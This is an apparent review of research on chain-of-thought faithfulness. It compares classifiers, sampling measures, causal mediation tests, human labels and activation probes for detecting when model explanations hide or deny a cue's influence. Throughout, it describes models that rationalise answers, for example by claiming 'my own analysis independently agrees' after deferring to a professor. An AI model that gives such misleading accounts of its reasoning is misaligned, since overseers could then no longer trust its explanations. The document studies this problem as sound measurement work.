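Suppose an experimenter has shown that a cue almost certainly caused a particular answer. The explanation may disclose the cue's influence, omit it or deny it. To call the explanation rationalised, the experimenter must show that it omits or misstates that influence and gives other reasons instead.

### Mentioning a cue and acknowledging its influence

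Suppose a professor's opinion made the model answer Hohokam to the temple-mound question. The explanation could treat the opinion in at least four ways:

| Treatment | What the explanation might contain | What a reader can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Only facts about the Hohokam | Nothing about the professor |
| Mention | "The professor suggests Hohokam. The Hohokam grew maize." | The prompt contained an opinion, which may or may not have mattered |
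| Acknowledgment | "I leaned toward Mississippian, but I will defer to the professor." | The opinion changed the answer |
| Denial | "The professor says Hohokam, and my own analysis independently agrees." | Something false |

Only the acknowledgment discloses the influence. The denial is more misleading than silence, but a search for the word "professor" would count it as disclosure.

A response can hide the cue's influence without rationalising the answer. The single word "Hohokam" does this, because it gives no reasons. When an explanation does give reasons, it matters whether they contributed to the answer. In two runs, for example, the model might answer "Hohokam" when it would have answered "Mississippian" without the professor's opinion. In the first run, the opinion leads the model to recall what the Hohokam grew, and the model chooses on that basis. In the second, the model settles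 on Hohokam as soon as it reads the opinion, then looks for facts that fit. The two explanations could be identical word for word. The first is incomplete, because its reasons contributed to the answer but it omits the opinion that prompted them. It only arguably meets the definition of a rationalised explanation, which the second clearly meets.

### Three classifiers, one set of responses

Even checking for an acknowledgment, which seems simple, gives unstable results. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 flips from his 12-model experiment.

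The simplest classifier searches each explanation for 38 word patterns, such as "the professor suggested", and counts any match as an acknowledgment of the cue. It classified 74.4% of the explanations as faithful. A second classifier starts with the same patterns, then sends each explanation without a match to three language models, which see at most 4,000 characters of it and decide by majority vote. This step can only add acknowledgments, and it raised the rate to 82.6%. The third classifier, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the cue served as a reason for the answer. It classified 69.7% of the explanations as faithful, which is the rate reported in Young's original study.

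The gap between the panel and Sonnet varies greatly by model:

| Model | Panel minus Sonnet | Sonnet | Patterns and panel | Patterns alone | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | +30.6 | 68.3% | 98.9% | 97.5% | 1,308 |
| OLMo-3-7B | +23.3 | 56.9% | 80.2% | 70.9% | 580 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | +20.7 | 75.3% | 96.0% | 93.2% | 750 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +20.0 | 74.8% | 94.8% | 91.6% | 1,193 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | +18.1 | 73.1% | 91.2% | 85.5% | 554 |
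| ERNIE-4.5-21B | +12.3 | 62.8% | 75.1% | 67.6% | 900 |
| QwQ-32B | +10.2 | 56.3% | 66.5% | 55.1% | 982 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +9.8 | 84.9% | 94.7% | 78.4% | 769 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | +7.7 | 89.9% | 97.6% | 94.4% | 899 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | +6.5 | 60.9% | 67.4% | 37.5% | 732 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | −2.6 | 39.7% | 37.1% | 26.5% | 612 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −9.1 | 81.0% | 71.9% | 66.5% | 997 |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first with the panel and seventh with Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B ranks ninth with the panel and third with Sonnet. Which of the two models appears more honest therefore depends on the classifier.

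The overall gap of 12.9 points understates how often the panel and Sonnet disagree on individual responses. They gave opposite verdicts on 2,768 of the 10,276 responses, or 27%. The panel alone judged 2,046 of these faithful and Sonnet alone judged 722 faithful, so many of the disagreements cancel out in the totals. With the cue that involved a grader, their faithfulness rates are only 2.9 points apart, but they disagree on 19% of the responses.

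Agreement was worst for the cue that offered someone's opinion. The panel judged 97.3% of those explanations faithful, and Sonnet judged 53.9% faithful. In 883 of their 885 disagreements, the panel judged the explanation faithful and Sonnet did not. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two classifiers agree no more than chance and 1 when they always agree, was only 0.06.

Young traces the disagreement to explanations that mention the professor's choice of B and continue: "After careful analysis of the chemical properties, I also arrive at B." The word-pattern classifier counts the mention as an acknowledgment, while Sonnet marks the explanation unfaithful because it presents the argument as independent. The better verdict depends on whether the professor's opinion caused the answer, which neither classifier checks. If it did, the sentence denies a real influence, but if the answer changed by chance,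 as an unknown share of these answers did, the sentence may be accurate.

Sonnet is sometimes the more lenient of the two. One explanation gave D as the answer most consistent with the "expected format", and Sonnet took this as a reference to the answer key in the prompt's metadata. A reader would be unlikely to guess from that phrase that the prompt contained an answer key.

Young had no human labels for these responses, so his data can't show which classifier is best. He recommends reporting a range across classifiers, which shows readers that the number is unstable. But the true rate of acknowledgment may fall outside this range, because word patterns detect mentions of the cue, while Sonnet is meant to detect dependence on it. A rate is easier to interpret if the experimenter states which of these the classifier looked for and publishes its instructions.

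### When silence might be incompleteness

Even with a perfect classifier of acknowledgments, explanations that don't mention the cue would still be open to interpretation. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava argue that experimenters confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A model's computation runs through many components at once, while an explanation is a sequence of words, so it has to select and compress. On their view, an explanation may omit the cue because any readable explanation has to omit many things.

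They test this by sampling. If an explanation omits the cue only because it is selective, other samples for the same question should sometimes include it. They generated 128 responses to each question with the cue and kept those that gave the cued answer after the model had originally given another. If n responses remain and c of them acknowledge the cue, then

faithful@k = the average over questions of 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

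where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. This is the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen responses acknowledges the cue. They used values of k up to 32 and dropped questions with fewer than 32 responses left.

The results differed sharply by cue. When the cue was a professor's opinion, faithful@16 reached almost 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 0.5 for two small Llama models. When the cue was an answer in a metadata tag or black squares marking the suggested option, faithful@k barely rose as k increased. Of two larger models, Qwen-3-32B had scores that rose for all three cues, while Llama-3.3-70B had scores that rose mainly for the professor's opinion.

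Zaman and Srivastava consider the steady rise in faithful@k for the professor cue a sign of incompleteness. But faithful@k cannot fall as k grows, and it rises whenever some responses acknowledge the cue and enough others don't. Suppose 10 of 100 responses to a question acknowledge the professor. Then faithful@1 is 10% and faithful@16 is 84%, although 90 of the 100 explanations don't acknowledge the professor.

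They also argue that if acknowledgments were random, the curves for different cues would have similar shapes and differ only in their base rates. But different base rates alone can make one curve steep and another flat. In single greedy responses, Gemma acknowledged the professor in 17% to 20% of its flips, depending on the question set, and the metadata tag in less than 1%. If each response acknowledged the cue independently, a 17% rate would give a faithful@16 of 95% and a 0.5% rate would give 8%, much like the measured curves.

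The judge's errors are another reason for doubt. Zaman and Srivastava used the language model gpt-oss-20b to detect acknowledgments and checked it against their own labels for 100 flips. Their percentages imply that it reported acknowledgments in 14 explanations and was right about five. It wrongly reported one in about 11% of the explanations that contained none. If it made such mistakes at random in every sample, faithful@16 would reach about 84% for a model that never acknowledges anything. The flat curves show that these mistakes must be much rarer for some cues, but the mistakes could account for part of the rise with the professor cue.

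Even with a perfect judge, faithful@k describes a set of responses, and acknowledging the cue in one response doesn't make the explanation in another complete. QwQ openly defers to the professor in one response, but a person who reads only the other, which associates the Hohokam with temple mounds, doesn't see that deference. Zaman and Srivastava concede that, in an individual case, the measure can't distinguish a model that always uses the cue but only sometimes reports it from one that is only occasionally faithful.

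They also describe the extra samples as a larger budget for explanation, but each sample has the same space as before. Acknowledging the cue takes only a sentence, so if some samples do, lack of space probably isn't why the others don't.

They are right in their more modest claim that not mentioning the cue doesn't prove an explanation is unfaithful. The stated reasons may have contributed to the answer, and other experiments test more directly whether they did.

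### Whether the stated reasons guided the answer

Causal mediation analysis divides a cue's effect into a part that passes through the explanation and a part that bypasses it. Zaman and Srivastava start with the uncued prompt and the explanation the model wrote for it, and record the probability of the cued answer. They then add the cue to the prompt but keep the explanation, and the change in probability is the direct effect. For the indirect effect, they keep the uncued prompt but substitute the explanation the model wrote when it saw the cue, and again measure the change from the starting probability. If the probability starts at 10%, and rises to 30% with the first change alone and to 50% with the second alone, the direct effect is 20 points and the indirect effect is 40.

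For the professor cue, the indirect effect was reliably above zero in all three small models and on all three question sets, even though the substituted explanations did not acknowledge the professor. An explanation can therefore lead the model to the cued answer without disclosing the cue. The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect for the metadata tag, as one would expect if the model simply copied the answer, but generally smaller for the black squares. In Qwen-3-32B, however, explanations under the metadata cue lowered the probability of the cued answer on average.

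These effects are averages over questions, so they don't show what happened in any one response. They also share a weakness with Macar and colleagues' transplants, because a persuasive case for a predetermined answer would shift the model's answer in the same way. A positive indirect effect shows that the explanation can carry the cue's influence, but not that the model needed the explanation while the cue was in the prompt.

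A simpler test keeps the cue, replaces the whole explanation with three dots and checks whether the answer changes. It can be applied to one response at a time. These are some of the results for flips whose explanations the judge had classified as not acknowledging the cue:

| Model | Cue | Question set | Explanations tested | Answer changed without the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Professor | ARC-Easy | 1,181 | 531 (45%) |
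| Gemma 3 4B | Professor | StrategyQA | 83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Black squares | ARC-Easy | 95 | 58 (61%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Metadata tag | OpenbookQA | 471 | 1 (0.2%) |
| Qwen-3-32B | Black squares | OpenbookQA | 65 | 47 (72%) |

If the answer stays the same when three dots replace the explanation, the cue was enough to produce it without any written reasoning. That fits rationalisation, as in almost all of the Llama-3.3-70B cases, though the reasoning could still have strengthened the answer. If the answer changes, the explanation apparently contributed to it. But three dots are an unusual replacement, and when the top options are nearly tied, they could change the answer for reasons unrelated to the missing text. Repeating the test with several neutral replacements, and measuring how often each one changes the answer, would make a single result easier to interpret.

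### Human labels for single explanations

Another approach is to ask people to judge each explanation. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, collected more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models answering 378 questions in logic, mathematics, biology and general knowledge. They set out to label each chain individually because a user needs to know whether a particular explanation is faithful. The prompts contained no inserted cues.

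Two experts in language-model reasoning read each question, explanation and final answer, then worked in three rounds:

1. Each annotator independently labeled the explanation faithful or unfaithful, recorded a level of confidence and identified the steps at fault.
2. They discussed the cases where they disagreed or had low confidence, and refined their list of warning signs.
3. They checked each other's labels against the refined list and discarded any case they still couldn't agree on.

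The warning signs fall into two groups. "Post-hoc reasoning" covers signs that the model built its argument around a predetermined answer, such as discussing only the option it chose. "Spurious reasoning chains" covers breaks in the argument, such as skipped steps or unexplained reversals.

The annotators' final labels agree closely, with a kappa between 0.81 and 0.97 depending on the subject. Because the annotators had discussed the difficult cases and dropped the unresolved ones, these figures don't measure how often two people would agree independently. Readers can also agree and still be wrong about what caused an answer. Shen and colleagues state that the model's internal reasoning is unobservable and that their labels rely on visible signals.

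One of their examples shows that a visible signal can be weak evidence of what caused an answer. The question was what "coma" originally stood for. The model traces the word to a Greek term for deep sleep and correctly concludes that it didn't stand for anything. The annotators labeled this unfaithful because the explanation overturned earlier reasoning without giving a reason. Yet the Greek origin is a good reason for the conclusion, and nothing in the text suggests that the model reached it in some other way.

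The labels show that two trained readers found recognized faults in an explanation, which is useful for studying what makes explanations look suspicious, but they don't show that a hidden influence produced the answer. Readers will also miss a rationalisation that reads smoothly, like the clean derivation Llama-3.1-8B wrote after receiving a cue to the correct algebra answer. Conversely, an explanation may skip a step and still report honestly what the model relied on.

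Angdembay and colleagues give further reasons for caution. In the version of the data they analyzed, 69% of the unfaithful labels were on explanations for wrong answers, compared with about 52% in the original paper's counts. They also think the annotators probably knew whether each answer was correct, which could have influenced what they noticed in the explanation.

### How well detectors match the human labels

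Researchers often measure a detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen unfaithful explanation than to a randomly chosen faithful one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every unfaithful explanation scores above every faithful one.

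Angdembay and colleagues tested several detectors against the human labels, separately for correct and incorrect answers. In their strongest method, GPT-4o-mini read the question, the options and the full response, without the correct answer, and scored unfaithfulness from 0 to 100. The others are automatic measures:

| Detector | AUROC on correct answers (95% interval) | AUROC on incorrect answers (95% interval) |
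|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | 0.830 (0.786–0.872) | 0.679 (0.633–0.721) |
| Effect of removing steps, reversed | 0.667 (0.592–0.736) | 0.530 (0.462–0.598) |
| Changes in the preferred answer between steps, reversed | 0.659 (0.588–0.730) | 0.481 (0.408–0.549) |
| Whether earlier text supports each step | 0.626 (0.556–0.696) | 0.541 (0.476–0.608) |

On incorrect answers, none of the automatic measures is distinguishable from chance. The judge still has some success there, but much less than on correct answers. Its AUROC across all answers is 0.782. A detector that uses only whether the answer is wrong scores 0.703 on the same explanations, so a detector can appear fairly good at finding unfaithfulness when it mainly finds mistakes.

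The reversed measures work in the opposite direction from what their designers intended. The step-removal test deletes one step at a time and measures how much the probability of the answer changes, on the theory that a faithful explanation contains steps the answer depends on. But a model that has really solved a problem can often rederive a missing step, so deleting it barely changes the probability. Among correct answers, the explanations that annotators called faithful therefore tended to get lower scores.

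The proportion of the judge's verdicts that are right depends on the threshold and on how common unfaithful explanations are, so an AUROC of 0.830 does not mean that 83% are right. Among the 789 correct answers, annotators labeled only 107 explanations unfaithful. At a threshold where the judge flags 20% of the faithful explanations, it would flag about 136 of the 682 faithful ones and, if the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, about 74 of the 107 unfaithful ones. Only 35% of its flags would then match the human labels.

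On incorrect answers, 233 of the 514 explanations are labeled unfaithful. The same calculation gives about 99 correct flags and 56 mistaken ones, so 64% of flags match the human label. A flag is more likely to match here because unfaithful labels are much more common, even though the judge is worse at separating unfaithful explanations from faithful ones.

### Probes trained on single pairs of answers

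Mirtaheri and Belkin take their labels from a cue experiment rather than from human readers. They trained probes to distinguish motivated responses, where the model switched to the cued option, from aligned ones, where it chose that option with or without the cue. One set of probes used activations from just before the explanation, and another used activations from its end. For the expert-opinion and metadata cues, they first removed explanations containing the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata".

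The probes that used activations from before the explanation did about as well as GPT-5-nano, which read the entire explanation. Those that used activations from the end of it did better, by a wide margin for Qwen-3-8B and Gemma-3-4B and a narrow one for Llama-3.1-8B. In a harder test, the early probes had to distinguish motivated responses from all others, including those that resisted the cue. Their AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.82.

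These results show that the activations contain information that predicts a switch. But the comparison with GPT-5-nano is uneven, because the probes learned from thousands of labeled examples of the same models and cues, while GPT-5-nano received only instructions. A fairer comparison would also train a text classifier on the labeled explanations.

In another test, Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes on activations to recover which option the cue had named. On one set of questions, the probe for a middle layer of Qwen was 99% accurate at the start of the explanation, fell close to chance (25%) in the middle and returned to 95% near the end. This suggests that the model comes back to the cue as it prepares to answer. But probes at the end of the explanation could also recover the cued option when the model's answer didn't follow it, so finding the cue in the activations doesn't prove that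 it determined the answer.

Labels based on a single pair of answers affect both a probe's training and its measured performance. The "motivated" label also includes cases where the model was nearly split between answers and any added sentence could have changed its choice. A probe trained on these labels learns to classify such cases as motivated reasoning. If a better probe correctly detected that the cue's recommendation had played no part, the evaluation would count that as an error.

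A probe could also score well by detecting whether the answer is correct. Mirtaheri and Belkin cue every option in turn, so an aligned response usually gives the right answer and a motivated one usually doesn't. Suppose a model gets 80% of four-option questions right without a cue, keeps its answer whenever the cue agrees, and switches to each other option equally often when that option is cued. The answer is correct in 80% of the aligned responses but only 7% of the motivated ones. A detector that used only correctness would have an AUROC of 0.87. Mirtaheri and Belkin don't establish which features their probes use, so reporting the results separately for correct and incorrect answers would be a valuable check.

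The question alone can also help predict the label. Angdembay and colleagues trained probes to separate silent flips from responses to problems the model had solved without help. On new examples, the AUROC was 0.752 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.835 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Probes that received only the question reached 0.646 and 0.664, probably because the flips came from harder problems.

Difficulty doesn't seem to explain everything. When Angdembay and colleagues applied the Llama probes to wrong answers with human labels, the full-response probes averaged an AUROC of 0.616 across layers, while the question-only probes fell to 0.413. The full-response probes apparently detected something that flips share with explanations people call unfaithful, but no one has identified what it is. The same transfer failed for Qwen.

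If experimenters sample the answers instead of using greedy decoding, some answers change by chance, which makes the labels even less reliable. In the 1,000-question example, about 100 responses would count as motivated, more than a third of them on questions where the cue has no effect. About 20 would count as aligned, roughly a third of them on questions where the cue has a strong effect. A detector that perfectly identified the responsive questions would have an AUROC of only 0.63 against these labels.

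Repeated runs with the cue and with a placebo would provide better labels, because the probe could then learn to predict the cue's measured effect on each question. But the labels would still describe only the effect on the answer, so two explanations that followed equally strong cues would get the same label even if one gave reasons that helped produce the answer and the other gave reasons that had no effect on it.
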